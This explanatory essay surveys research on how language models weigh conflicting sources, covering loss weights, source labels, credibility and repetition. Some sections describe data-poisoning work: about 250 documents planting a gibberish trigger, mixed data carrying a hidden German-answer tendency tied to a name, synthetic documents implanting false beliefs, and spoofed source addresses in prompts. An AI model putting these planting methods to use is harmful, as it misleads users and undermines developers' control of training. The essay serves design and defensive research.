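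The same formula applies to obedience when sample conversations resolve a conflict in opposite ways. Suppose the assistant follows the shop's system prompt over the customer in 300 conversations and does the reverse in 700 older ones. A model that predicts these replies as well as possible will follow the system prompt 30 per cent of the time. A loss weight of 10 on the 300 raises this to 3,000/3,700, or 81 per cent. The weight has to go on the assistant's replies, because a higher weight on the text of the system prompts would teach the model to predict system prompts rather than follow them.

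### How closely models follow the formula

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems that came with both a correct and an incorrect solution. The experiments varied the number of solutions of each kind instead of their loss weights, but the two are equivalent in the formula. When the incorrect solutions all followed one consistent false rule and were as common as the correct ones, models of 418 million to 3 billion parameters assigned the correct solution between 49 and 51 per cent of the probability, almost exactly its 50 per cent share of the data. When the false rule supplied 60 per cent of the solutions, models preferred its answer in 72 per cent of comparisons. When it supplied 80 per cent, they preferred its answer in 90 per cent.

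Scattered errors did less well than consistent ones. In models of 86 million parameters, the correct solution got 59 per cent of the probability when each problem also had one random error. In a related measurement with four random errors for every correct solution, the correct solution got 36 per cent, though it made up only 20 per cent of the data. But one consistent false rule also lost some probability to the correct answer, and on the main set of problems, models smaller than 86 million parameters did not prefer the correct answer even to random errors. For the designer, a mistake that many websites copy from one another is more dangerous than independent mistakes, because it keeps its full share of the probability while independent mistakes partly cancel out.

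Large-scale pretraining is closer to this contradictory case than to the cats and dogs. A model that reads most of its data at most once has little chance to memorise every document, and it can't predict much of the text with certainty anyway. In the experiments in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), which follow common practice here, the models typically read less than one full pass of the web text but about 100 passes of a small curated source. That much repetition may make the curated source more like the cats and dogs, because once the model has memorised its wording, further copies add little.

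### When a small source is not learned at all

Developers usually weight sources in pretraining through the data mixture, the share of training tokens that comes from each source. Sampling the manuals ten times as often has the same effect in the formula as giving them a loss weight of 10. Gu and colleagues report that more than 95 per cent of the training tokens for OLMo 2, an openly documented family of models, come from the web and less than 0.1 per cent come from Wikipedia.

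The share formula assumes that the model learns the disputed fact at all. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) documents that models recall even undisputed facts correctly more often when those facts appear more often in the training data. Gu and colleagues found that this dependence can be abrupt. They mixed invented biographies into web text and tested whether models could complete facts such as a person's birthplace. A model with 410 million parameters recalled almost none of the facts when biographies made up 30 per cent of the mixture or less, but 80 per cent of them when biographies made up 40 per cent. Longer training barely helped below the threshold. At a share of 20 per cent, a model with 70 million parameters still recalled almost nothing after seeing each biography about 3,000 times.

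They explain this by limited capacity. A model of fixed size reduces its loss most by storing whatever helps to predict the most text. Until a fact is frequent enough, the model reduces its loss more by using that capacity on web text. In their experiments, the frequency a fact needed was roughly inversely proportional to the model's size raised to the power 1.15, so doubling the size cut the required frequency by a little more than half. A designer who tests a mixture on a small model may therefore conclude that the manuals have no effect, when a larger model would learn them.

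One remedy was to discard part of the trusted source so that the remaining facts appeared more often within the same share of the mixture. Keeping 56 per cent of the biographies raised the 410-million-parameter model's recall from near zero to about 40 per cent of the facts in the full set, but keeping 62.5 per cent left it near zero. Another remedy was to add short restatements of the main facts. For real biographies from Wikipedia, restatements amounting to a tenth of the original text quadrupled the number of facts learned. A designer with a large library of manuals may therefore do better to repeat the most important specifications than to raise the weight of every page slightly.

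### Whether the number or the share of bad documents matters

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that adding clean data often doesn't dilute a malicious source, although it should if volume dilutes a trusted one. They pretrained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data containing a few documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. One hundred such documents were too few, but about 250 were enough at every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens. The number of bad examples also mattered far more than their share in fine-tuning, even when the amount of clean data rose from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

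This is compatible with the share formula, which counts only documents that address the same question. Clean documents almost never contain the phrase, so nB is close to zero and almost all the examples of what should follow the phrase come from the bad documents. Raising the loss weight on trusted manuals would not help, because the manuals don't contain the phrase. A bad document about a bicycle's range, however, competes with every other document that gives the range.

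The near-constant number also fits the thresholds that Gu and colleagues measured. The number of times a fact must appear is its required frequency multiplied by the amount of data. The main models in the poisoning study were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so their data grew in proportion to their size. If the required frequency scales as size to the power −1.15, the required number scales as size to the power −0.15 and falls by only about a third between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Learning biographies is different from learning trigger phrases, so some of this agreement may be coincidence.

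The share of bad data does matter in some settings. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, cite an attack on preference data that failed when less than about 5 per cent of the data was bad. Preference data are the comparisons between replies that developers use in reinforcement learning. Souly and colleagues also found that continued training on clean data slowly weakened the behaviour they had planted. They did not test whether that behaviour survives the post-training of a chat model.

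In their own experiments, Clarke and colleagues found that adding clean data made bad data more effective. They fine-tuned a small language model on 5,000 examples that carried a hidden tendency to answer in German and that all contained the same name. On their own, these examples had no effect on the model's later conversations. When they added 100,000 ordinary examples of the same task without the name, the model answered in German in 72 per cent of conversations that mentioned the name and in none of the others. Removing the name from the training data eliminated the effect.

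They suggest that the bad examples alone don't show whether the tendency goes with the task or with the name, and that the clean examples show it goes with the name. A designer who tests one source's documents separately and finds no harm could therefore miss a problem that appears only when those documents are mixed with others.

### When the model can see the source

The name in those experiments worked like a mark of origin, and such a mark also changes the effect of a loss weight. Suppose every manual begins with the manufacturer's name and every forum post with the forum's. The text before the disputed number now differs between the two sources, so the model can predict 100 kilometres for one source and 200 for the other. Among documents that begin with the manufacturer's name, the share of the manuals' figure is wA·nA/(wA·nA). The loss weight cancels out, leaving a share of 1, and the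 model can again fit all of its data.

If every training document shows its source, the formula also doesn't specify what the model should answer when a customer asks about the range without mentioning a source. *Formality is Favored* (2024) proposes that something other than the loss weight then affects the answer. According to the paper, models learn how well texts with a given feature, such as a newspaper's style, agree with the rest of the data, and when sources conflict, they favour texts with features linked to high agreement.

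Real documents usually fall between the two extremes, because a manual is recognisable by its style even without a heading. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising the marks that distinguish sources before mixing their data, as a possible defence against hidden tendencies. That would also keep a loss weight effective, since the model could no longer tell the manuals from the forum posts. But it would discard the information the model needs to learn which source deserves more trust. Designers who add source labels are trying to supply that information.

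## Labelling sources in the training text

A source label can be as simple as the line "Source: manufacturer" at the top of each bicycle manual. The designer hopes that the model will then rely more on the manuals than on documents labelled as coming from a forum. This works only if something leads the model to treat the two labels differently. That could be the meaning of the words in the label, or how well the documents that carry the label agree with the rest of the training data.

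### Two invented news sources

Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, ran an early test of whether a model can learn how reliable a source is. They invented 60 chatbots and two news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, and fine-tuned GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion parameters, on short reports about the chatbots. The sources described each chatbot differently. TechNews might report that a chatbot answered in German, and BusinessNews that it answered with antonyms. For 40 of the chatbots, the data also included unattributed descriptions that agreed with one of the two sources. Each source's reliability was the proportion of these unattributed descriptions that agreed with it.

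The researchers then asked the model what the other 20 chatbots did. The model gave TechNews's account 98 per cent of the time when TechNews had a reliability of 100 per cent, 100 per cent of the time at a reliability of 90 per cent, and 92 per cent of the time at 75 per cent. At 50 per cent, where neither source was better, it gave TechNews's account 60 per cent of the time, fairly close to an even split.

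These figures show which source the model preferred, but not how strongly. A model that always outputs its more probable answer could match TechNews every time even if it preferred that source only modestly, so the 92 per cent doesn't mean that the model trusted TechNews more than its record justified.

The test also measured only recall. When Berglund and colleagues tried to get the model to act like the chatbot that the better source had described, the early results were inconclusive. Because the reports and the confirming descriptions were in the same round of training, the model may have learned both sources' accounts equally well and ignored BusinessNews when it answered.

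### Random strings as labels

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) split training into two stages to test whether a label's track record changes what a model learns afterwards. They call this effect implicit meta-learning, meaning that ordinary training changes how much a model later learns from one kind of text compared with another.

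Researchers fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an openly available model with 2.8 billion parameters, on text about famous people whose names they had replaced with random aliases. Definitions linked the aliases to the names. In the definition "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", "qwerty" is the label, "xyz" is the alias and "Cleopatra" is the person's name. The labels were random six-character strings, so the model couldn't rely on a meaning it had picked up in pretraining.

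In the first stage, the model trained on definitions linking aliases to famous people, along with questions and answers about the aliases. Each definition carried one of two labels. Definitions with the reliable label always matched the answers. If one linked xyz to Cleopatra, the answer to "What did xyz do?" was "Queen". Definitions with the unreliable label never matched, so one might link abc to Socrates while the answers about abc described someone else. The model made 20 passes through this material.

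In the second stage, the model read definitions of new aliases under both labels, without any questions or answers about them. Nothing in this stage rewarded the model for treating the labels differently. The researchers then asked about the new aliases and counted an answer as right if it fitted the definition. The model answered more accurately about aliases whose definitions had the formerly reliable label. The difference was small but persisted across 20 runs, each with new random strings. It was larger when the researchers asked directly, "What is the name of xyz?"

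The model learned to predict the text of both sets of definitions about equally well, so this difference did not appear in the training loss. Only the model's answers showed that it relied on one set more than the other. A designer who monitors just the training loss would miss the effect of a label.

### When the label makes a difference

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also varied how consistent the labels were. A share α of the definitions under the reliable label fitted the answers, and the same share under the unreliable label did not. This α is unrelated to the trust weight α. When α was 0.5, the label carried no information and had no effect, and the model absorbed definitions according to whether the questions and answers supported them.

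At a consistency of 0.95, the label outweighed that support. The model absorbed false definitions under the reliable label more than true definitions under the unreliable one. An ideal reasoner who accepted the answers would not do this, because the answers about an alias contradict a false definition no matter how good the label's record is. For the bicycle shop, a wrong figure in one manual could override correct figures elsewhere because the other manuals are nearly always right.

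Word order also mattered. The effect appeared when the name came last, after the label and the alias. When the name came before the alias, the model could barely answer direct questions, which fits a known weakness: models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". When the label came last, after the alias and the name, direct questions showed no effect and ordinary questions only a weak one. A model that reads from left to right has already predicted the name before it reaches the label. Designers should therefore put labels before the claims they apply to.

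Among Pythia models, the effect first became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters, but this is probably not a strict minimum. The experiment depends on facts that smaller models may not have learned, such as that Socrates did not live in Britain. When the researchers replaced the famous people with whole numbers and trained a much smaller model from scratch, they still found a weak effect. They also reproduced the effect in three other families of language models and in an image classifier.

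The two-stage experiment is better evidence that a bad record lowers a label's weight than that a good record raises it. The second stage included some definitions with a third label, which the model had never seen. When asked directly for the names, the model did better on these definitions than on those with the reliable label. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain this. When the model read all the material in a single stage, it did better with the reliable label than with the new one. A designer who compares only a trusted label with a distrusted one can't tell whether a good record raised the first label's weight or a bad record lowered the second's, so the comparison should include a new label.

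### Why training might produce the effect

The researchers proposed two explanations, which could both be true. The first concerns gradients. The gradient of a loss is the direction in which the parameters would have to move for that loss to rise fastest, and training moves them the opposite way. Let g_d be the gradient of the loss on a definition, g_q the gradient of the loss on a question about the same alias, and η the size of the training step. In the simplest form of training, a step on the definition changes the loss on the question by about

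−η (g_d · g_q)

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive and learning the definition also improves the answer. If they are at right angles, the dot product is zero, and the model learns to predict the definition's text without getting better at answering the question. This would explain how two sets of definitions can have the same training loss but different effects on the answers.

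According to the gradient-alignment hypothesis, the first stage changes the model's parameters so that this product is larger under the reliable label. Krasheninnikov and colleagues checked this with definitions the model had not yet read, and found that the gradients of definitions and questions were better aligned when the definitions had the reliable label.

They suggest that small batches, the sets of examples used for each training step, could be the cause. Training on small batches tends to produce parameters for which different batches have similar gradients, and this tendency weakens as the batches grow. The label's effect also weakened as batches grew and practically disappeared when every step used the whole dataset. But the model's accuracy on all the material fell at the same time, so the disappearance may have had another cause.

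According to the selective-retrieval hypothesis, the difference instead lies in how the model answers questions. The model would store definitions with different labels in different parts of its parameters and learn during the first stage that the reliable definitions help with the questions and the others don't. It would then store new definitions near old ones with the same label and continue to draw mainly on the reliable group.

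To test this, the researchers trained a simple classifier to identify the label under which an alias had been defined from the model's internal activity during a question. With the usual word order, the classifier did no better than guessing, so the model probably doesn't look up an alias's label when it answers. The researchers consider it plausible that the model instead searches only where it keeps reliable definitions and finds noise if the alias isn't there.

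The difference between the hypotheses matters if a designer later changes their mind about a source. Suppose the shop learns that the forum was right. If the model stored the forum's claims but doesn't use them, a few examples in which forum posts prove correct might make it start using the rest. If the model never connected those claims to the questions, it would have to be trained on the posts again. A designer could test which hypothesis is right by training the model on examples that support some of the forum's old claims and then asking it about the others.

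### Web addresses in pretraining

Ordinary pretraining data differs greatly from random strings and aliases, and its most readily available label is the website's address. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put the site's address, such as en.wikipedia.org, at the top of every document for the first 90 per cent of training and left it out for the last 10 per cent so that the model would also work without it. The address had a loss weight of zero, so the model used it to predict the document but wasn't trained to predict the address itself.

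A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained in this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 per cent on ten tests of knowledge and reasoning. An ordinary model of the same size averaged 55.7 per cent with 160 billion tokens and needed 240 billion to reach 56.7 per cent.

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, found a larger reduction in training data with a model of about the same size trained on educational web pages. With web addresses, 60 billion tokens were enough to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion, but only when the test prompts included five worked examples. They left the address out of a random tenth of the text throughout training. When they tried the schedule used by Gao and colleagues, with all the unlabelled text at the end, they found no gain, possibly because the data, model and testing software were different.

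A model can learn faster from source labels without trusting some sources more. Gao and colleagues replaced each site's address with a random string, so pages from the same site still shared a label, but the label no longer named the site. The model still scored 56.7 per cent. The benefit therefore came from grouping documents by site, not from anything the model already associated with the word "wikipedia". Labels that gave only the ending of the address, such as "org", helped less, with a score of 56.2 per cent.

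Gao and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The model may learn which groups of documents are useful and give them priority, which would amount to a trust weight. Or it may use the labels to organise the text without assessing any group's quality. Average test scores can't distinguish the two. Gao and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li, in which a special token in front of invented biographies helped a model memorise more of them when the rest of the data was unrelated text. This shows that a label can help determine what a model stores when its capacity is limited. But the data contained no conflicting accounts of the same people, so the experiment doesn't show that the label made the model favour one source's claims over another's.

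Labels other than addresses can also speed up training if they are detailed enough. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, labelled web pages with an automatic grader's score for educational value. Rounding the score to a whole number, which left three grades, made no noticeable difference, but keeping one decimal place saved as much training as web addresses did. Similarly, a fixed scheme with 576 combinations of topic and format had no effect, while free-form topics written by a language model saved about 20 billion tokens out of 100 billion. Using addresses and detailed scores together helped early in training, but the advantage had gone by the end.

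This result is discouraging for a designer who plans to mark every document as trusted, ordinary or doubtful, because three grades may give the model too little information about the text that follows. But the experiment tested that plan only indirectly, since the lowest-scoring pages had already been removed from the data and the researchers measured how fast the model learned, not which documents it believed.

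Developers have adopted such labels for large models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a model whose training examples each began with a readable label giving the type of content, the language, the subject area and the source. At first, the developers trained the model to predict the label as well as the text. After about 3.8 trillion tokens, they kept the labels but stopped training the model to predict them. They reasoned that the model had learned to use the labels by then, and that further training should focus on the documents.

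### Putting the label in a prompt, or leaving it out

A label from pretraining can also change a model's answers when someone puts it in a prompt. Gao and colleagues gave their model common-sense questions without worked examples. It answered 54.7 per cent correctly with no web address in the prompt, 60.9 per cent with the address of a trivia site, and 53.6 per cent with the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. Addresses the researchers made up also helped on some tests.

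The model has learned what sort of text usually follows each address. That is different from learning which sources to believe when a question mentions none.

These addresses are ordinary text, so anyone who can write into the conversation can add one. A stranger's web page could open with the manufacturer's address. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi enclosed their labels between two new special tokens, which a chat template could protect as it does role markers. The template would still have to attach the right label to each document.

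A model trained only on labelled documents can perform worse when the labels are missing. Gao and colleagues labelled every document throughout training and then tested the model without labels. Its average score was 50.3 per cent, more than five points below an ordinary model's. Removing the labels from a tenth of the training data prevented this drop.

That precaution may not be enough when the model is given only a short text. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained models on sentences from 32 artificial grammars. Five choices between two sets of rules determined each grammar, and a label could reveal some or all of those choices. They hid the labels on half the training sentences and all the test sentences.

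On average, models trained with and without labels predicted the unlabelled test sentences equally well, but their performance differed greatly at the start of a sentence. Given only the first five symbols, a model trained without labels completed the sentence grammatically 81 per cent of the time, while a model trained with full labels never did. Given 25 symbols, both succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time, and a model trained with partial labels did best, at 88 per cent.

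Higuchi and colleagues found that the models trained with detailed labels could not identify the grammar from five symbols. The labels had often supplied that information during training. If something similar happens with real text, a model trained on labelled manuals may be worse at recognising two unlabelled lines that a customer pastes from a manual. The designer can test for this with passages of different lengths.

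### Credible names and explicit warnings

The experiments with random strings suggest that a model learns how reliable each label has been. They don't show whether it also uses what it already knows about credible sources, such as universities and government agencies. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this with realistic documents. They trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a chat model with 70 billion parameters, to believe false claims, for example that professional bakers bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. For each claim, another language model wrote 40,000 supporting documents, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers.

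The researchers cite implicit meta-learning as their reason for testing whether the documents' credibility mattered. They had the documents rewritten in several versions. One attributed the claims to well-known people and institutions, one to believable but fictional ones, and one to nobody in particular. The model believed the claims to about the same extent in all three cases. Replacing technical language with everyday language reduced belief on some tests, particularly where the model had to judge highly technical text. But those rewrites also made the documents more generic, so the loss of credibility may not have caused the drop in belief.

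Explicit warnings had surprisingly little effect. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every document stating that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. In another version, they added a summary of the false account and pointed out which parts were wrong. Both notices reduced belief in claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as an inverse-cube law of gravity, but made little or no difference to more plausible claims. Training on the documents changed the model's beliefs even though, when the researchers asked it whether such a document was trustworthy, it noticed the warning and answered that the document was false.

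An instruction to pretend did prevent belief. The researchers trained the model on conversations instead of documents, with a system prompt that set out the false account, called it false and told the model to act as if it were true. Without that prompt, the trained model no longer held the false belief. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role without changing its ordinary answers. The model could also copy the false account from the prompt, leaving it little to learn, but this can't fully explain the result because the longer warning also summarised the account and didn't prevent belief. The same instruction was less effective at the top of a document than in a conversation.

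These results are a reason for designers not to keep an unreliable source in the data and rely on a warning to neutralise it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found a similar weakness in a small side experiment, where they used the ordinary words "is" and "is not" as labels without first giving those labels a track record. The model absorbed the "is" statements better than the "is not" statements when asked for a name, but not when asked about facts such as the person's country.

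### Why some labels worked and others did not

The random strings had a track record and changed the model's later learning, even though they were meaningless. The names of famous institutions and the warnings had little effect; they were meaningful, but nothing in the fine-tuning data gave them a track record. This suggests that a label's influence during training comes mainly from its track record. However, three other differences between the experiments could explain some of the contrast.

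All 40,000 documents that Slocum and colleagues gave the model about the claim supported it, so the model could reduce its training loss only by learning to predict the claim, whoever made it. Similarly, a loss weight makes no difference when only one source addresses a question. By contrast, *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) shows that when two sources in a prompt contradict each other, their characteristics affect which one a model follows.

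The number of documents may also have hidden an effect of credibility. Models in the same study usually started to believe a claim at between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. With 40,000, even the least credible version may have been enough to make the model believe the plausible claims. A comparison at 2,000 documents would be more likely to show a difference.

Finally, the two studies looked for effects of different sizes. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found a small difference by averaging over hundreds of aliases and 20 runs. An effect that small could be hard to see in a comparison based on a modest number of claims. They also note that they used toy datasets and that researchers still need to reproduce the effect with the kind of data used to train real models. The credibility test is closer to such data, and its results give little support to the idea that models automatically learn more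 from documents that look reputable.

If a label's record determines how much a model trusts it, a designer can still set that trust, but only by choosing the training data. The shop could label its manuals and forum posts, then add questions and answers that agree with the manuals wherever the two conflict. This would give the manuals' label the same kind of record as the reliable string. Without such examples, the record depends on the rest of the data, and widely copied mistakes could make the manuals' label look unreliable. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could mislead a model in this way if enough documents support them.

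A weight assigned in this way would cover the manuals' facts, not any instructions in them.

A designer can check whether the label works by training two copies of the model on documents about invented bicycles. The first copy's documents give each bicycle one range under the manuals' label and a different range under the forum's. The second copy's documents are the same but with the labels exchanged, so that any preference for the figures themselves cancels out. The designer then asks both copies for the ranges without mentioning a source. If the answers follow the manuals' label in both copies, the label has a trust weight. If the model favours neither source, but gives the correct figure for each when the question names it, the model has learned which source gave which figure and the label has no weight. Comparing both labels with a third that is new to the model shows whether the manuals'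 label has gained weight or the forum's has lost it.

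## Measuring how much weight a model gives to named sources of fact

The information a trained model reads usually comes with the name of its source. When the shop's assistant finds a page where a newspaper or a government agency gives a bicycle's range, its answer moves some way towards that figure. A designer can measure this change without access to the training data or parameters.

### Asking a question twice

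Ashkinaze and colleagues did this on a large scale with a benchmark called Learn2Discern. The questions had numerical answers, such as the percentage of Americans who viewed God as a judge in 1973. After a model answered, they told it that a news outlet had given a different or matching figure, then asked it to answer again. The outlet's figure was the true answer multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3. The 132 outlets were real news sites, 22 for each combination of three levels of popularity and two of reliability. The reliability scores combined several published sets of ratings.

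In this test, source discernment is the rank correlation between an outlet's reliability and how far the answer moved. A rank correlation compares only the order of the values, not their sizes. It is 1 if more reliable outlets always produce larger movements, 0 if there is no relationship, and −1 if more reliable outlets always produce smaller movements.

Across 13 models and about 670,000 trials, source discernment ranged from 0.02 for Qwen2.5-14B to 0.06 for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Popularity had about twice the influence of reliability, but both overall correlations were tiny (0.07 and 0.03). Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that models learn to use popularity as a stand-in for trustworthiness.

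The measure could account for part of the low score. A question whose answer runs into the billions produces large movements whichever outlet makes the claim, and mixing such questions with percentages pulls the correlation towards zero. A second measure avoids this by comparing two outlets on the same question with the same multiplier, and counting how often the model moved further for the more reliable one. All 13 models scored 0.51 or 0.52, where chance is 0.50. Ties count as half, which pulls the score towards 0.50, and they must have been common because the models left about half of their answers unchanged. But even if half of the pairs were ties, a score of 0.52 would mean that the model moved further for the more reliable outlet in only 54 per cent of the remaining pairs.

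Larger and newer models did no better. GPT-5, the newest in the test, scored 0.03. These models did improve at what Ashkinaze and colleagues call truth discernment, which means moving further in response to claims that bring them closer to the truth. The researchers argue that better reasoning helps a model spot an implausible number, while judging an outlet takes specific knowledge about it.

A user's claim that "this newspaper said so" could be dismissed as hearsay. Ashkinaze and colleagues therefore retested two models, either telling them that a web search had confirmed the attribution or showing them the claim as a retrieved snippet, and got similar results. A harder objection is that an outlet's general reliability may be a poor guide to whether it has copied a World Bank statistic correctly. The researchers chose news sites because they cover many topics, but accept that credibility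 can depend on the claim.

### Misjudging a source and ignoring one's own judgement

The model could score this low because it misjudges the outlets, or because it judges them correctly but doesn't act on that judgement. To separate the two, Ashkinaze and colleagues prompted the model to rate the outlet's reliability from 0 to 1 before answering again, and to change its answer more for reliable outlets.

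The models' ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the published scores, so they contained some information about the outlets' reliability. The shifts in the models' answers had a correlation of 0.46 with their own ratings, and of only 0.089 with the published scores. Both failures therefore contribute, since the ratings were only partly accurate and the answers only partly followed them. The 0.46 is more surprising, because the models had just been instructed to use their ratings. If the shop printed an accurate reliability score beside every page the assistant retrieves, the assistant would no longer need to judge reliability itself, but its answers might still not follow the scores.

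The rating prompt and a prompt that set out the steps of Bayesian updating both raised source discernment. But the Bayesian prompt also made models update too far in general and abandon correct answers more often. A third prompt, which asked models to check whether their first answer had been right, helped them keep correct answers.

### When two sources contradict each other

The shop's assistant will often find two figures on two pages and have no firm answer of its own. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert tested this case with invented people, buildings and organisations, so that nothing from pretraining could settle the matter. They gave 13 openly available models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families two tables that differed in one detail, and asked which detail was correct. Their measure is

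preference = P(A, with sources named) − P(A, with no sources named)

where P(A) is the probability the model gives to the first table's answer. If that probability is 50 per cent without sources, and 70 per cent once a government agency stands behind A and a social media user behind B, the preference for the agency is 20 points. They ran every pair in both orders, because models tend to favour a position.

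All 13 models preferred information with a source to information without one. Overall, they ranked government agencies first and newspapers second, above private individuals and social media users. Eleven models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. All the models leaned towards newspapers with higher circulations over other newspapers, and towards social media accounts with more followers over other accounts. A person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

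Other experiments also found that models distinguish broad kinds of source. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that the same false claim changes models' answers far more often when the prompt attributes it to an apparently credible outside source than when the user states it as a belief. In *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested 27 models on two sets of questions and found that documents had more influence than users in 39 of the 54 combinations of model and question set. Post-training increased documents' relative influence. In the Llama family, the ratio of the user's influence to the document's fell from 1.19 before post-training to 0.85 after it.

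These results don't contradict the near-zero scores on Learn2Discern, where every source was a news site. A model may rank an agency above a stranger and still be unable to rank two newspapers, or to apply a ranking when it already has an answer. The shop would therefore learn little about how the assistant would choose between two review sites from a test comparing the manufacturer with an anonymous forum user.

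Asking a model which source it finds more credible is a poor substitute for testing how it handles conflicting tables. Schuster and colleagues compared models' answers to the direct question with their behavior in such tests. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the direct question produced a stronger preference for the same source, but in 38 the preference reversed.

With real names, preferences also depend on the subject. In *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) attached different publishers to matching content and had 12 models choose between the items. Models chose papers labelled as from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96 per cent of the time when the topic was health and 19 per cent when it was computer vision. That difference is sensible, but others are not. For example, GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80 per cent of comparisons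 under its name, but in only 53 per cent under its X handle. A designer should therefore test a source under the exact name the assistant will see.

### Repeating a claim

A second page that only copies the first contains no new evidence. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) derives an exact standard under which a report that passes on earlier reports without adding an observation should not change an ideal reasoner's belief.

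Schuster and colleagues found that models depart from this standard far enough to reverse their own preferences. They set a table from a government agency against a claim from social media, and presented the social media claim in three ways. When two accounts each had their own copy of the social media table, every model preferred the social media claim, and the preference shifted by 34 points on average. When one account's table appeared twice, every model again preferred the social media claim, and the preference shifted by 30 points. When a single table named both accounts in its heading, the models still preferred the government's claim, and the preference shifted by only 6 points.

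The models responded mostly to repeated text. An ideal reasoner would treat these cases in almost the opposite way. It would give more weight to a figure that two accounts had reached independently, whether the accounts were named above one table or two, and no extra weight to a figure that one account had repeated.

People show a related effect, which *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) traces to a 1977 experiment in which students rated 60 statements over three sessions, with some statements repeated. The paper also reports that the effect of repetition in simulated social media varies between models, so the consistency across 13 models may not extend to every setting.

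Schuster and colleagues instructed the models to assess the credibility of the sources behind each answer and to disregard simple repetition. This weakened the effect, but in most cases not enough to restore the original order of preference.

Training worked better. The researchers trained a copy of Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models in the study, to give the same probabilities when a table appeared twice as the original gave when it appeared once. The training used newspapers and private individuals, and the test used government agencies and social media accounts, so the copy couldn't succeed by memorising particular kinds of source. When a government agency's claim conflicted with a claim that had no source, the training and a prompt about credibility together cut the effect of repetition by 79 per cent, from 45.9 points to 9.6. The model kept 72.5 per cent of its original preference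 for the agency, which fell from 29.6 points to 21.5. When the agency's claim conflicted with one from a social media account, the effect fell by 78 per cent. Nobody has shown that the method works on a large model or on ordinary web pages.

The shop could also combine duplicates before the model reads them. If its software finds the same sentence about a bicycle's range on three pages, it can give the model the sentence once, with the names of all three sources above it. This arrangement did the least damage. Exact copies are easy to find, but reworded ones are harder, and Schuster and colleagues warn that removing duplicates without regard to their sources would be inappropriate in a realistic system.

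### When the name outweighs the evidence

A source's name can also affect a model's judgment more than the content beside it. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) tested vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They showed the models screenshots of news articles, changing only the name at the top of the page, and asked whether the source was credible. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average odds of "yes" against "no" ranged from about 550 to 1 for the *New York Times* to about 1 to 100 for the *National Enquirer*. The model's ranking of the eight outlets correlated at 0.88 with a professional rating service's. A picture of the logo, without the name in text, produced much the same ranking.

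Liao and Cao then wrote each article in two versions with the same facts. One cited named sources and public records, and the other relied on anonymous sources and sensational language. The outlet's reputation affected the model's credibility judgements about 1.8 times as much as the evidence did. A poorly sourced article under a reputable name still had odds of about 5 to 1 in favour of credibility, while a well-sourced one under a disreputable name had odds of almost 3 to 1 against. The model gave the evidence too little weight even though it could detect the difference. When asked whether the article cited specific sources, its answer depended almost entirely on the content rather than the outlet.

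The question was about the source's credibility, though, so some reliance on the name is reasonable. A question about whether a particular fact was true might have produced a smaller effect. The ratio also ranged from 0.4 to 3.4 across the seven models in the study.

To find where the model forms this judgement, Liao and Cao copied its internal activity from a run with one outlet's name into a run with another's, doing this separately for each of the 28 layers through which the model processes its input. Copying from the early layers changed almost nothing. From layer 19 onwards, the answer began to shift towards the first outlet's, and by layer 21 it had changed sign. In a model from a different family, the shift began at about the same relative depth. Shifting the activity at that depth along a direction associated with low credibility reduced the outlet's advantage over the evidence by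 41 per cent and left three quarters of the model's sensitivity to evidence intact. This lets a designer who has the parameters adjust the influence of reputation in general, but it doesn't correct the model's opinion of any one outlet.

Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, tested more recent models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash and DeepSeek-v4-Flash, on live web searches for products, hotels and academic papers. All 12 models preferred some websites and avoided others, and they largely agreed on which. Song and colleagues examined pairs of items where one met one more of the user's requirements than the other and the model chose only one of the two. When the worse item came from a preferred site and the better one from an avoided site, the typical model chose the worse item 68 per cent of the time. This fell to 2 per cent when the sites were reversed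 and 19 per cent when both were neutral.

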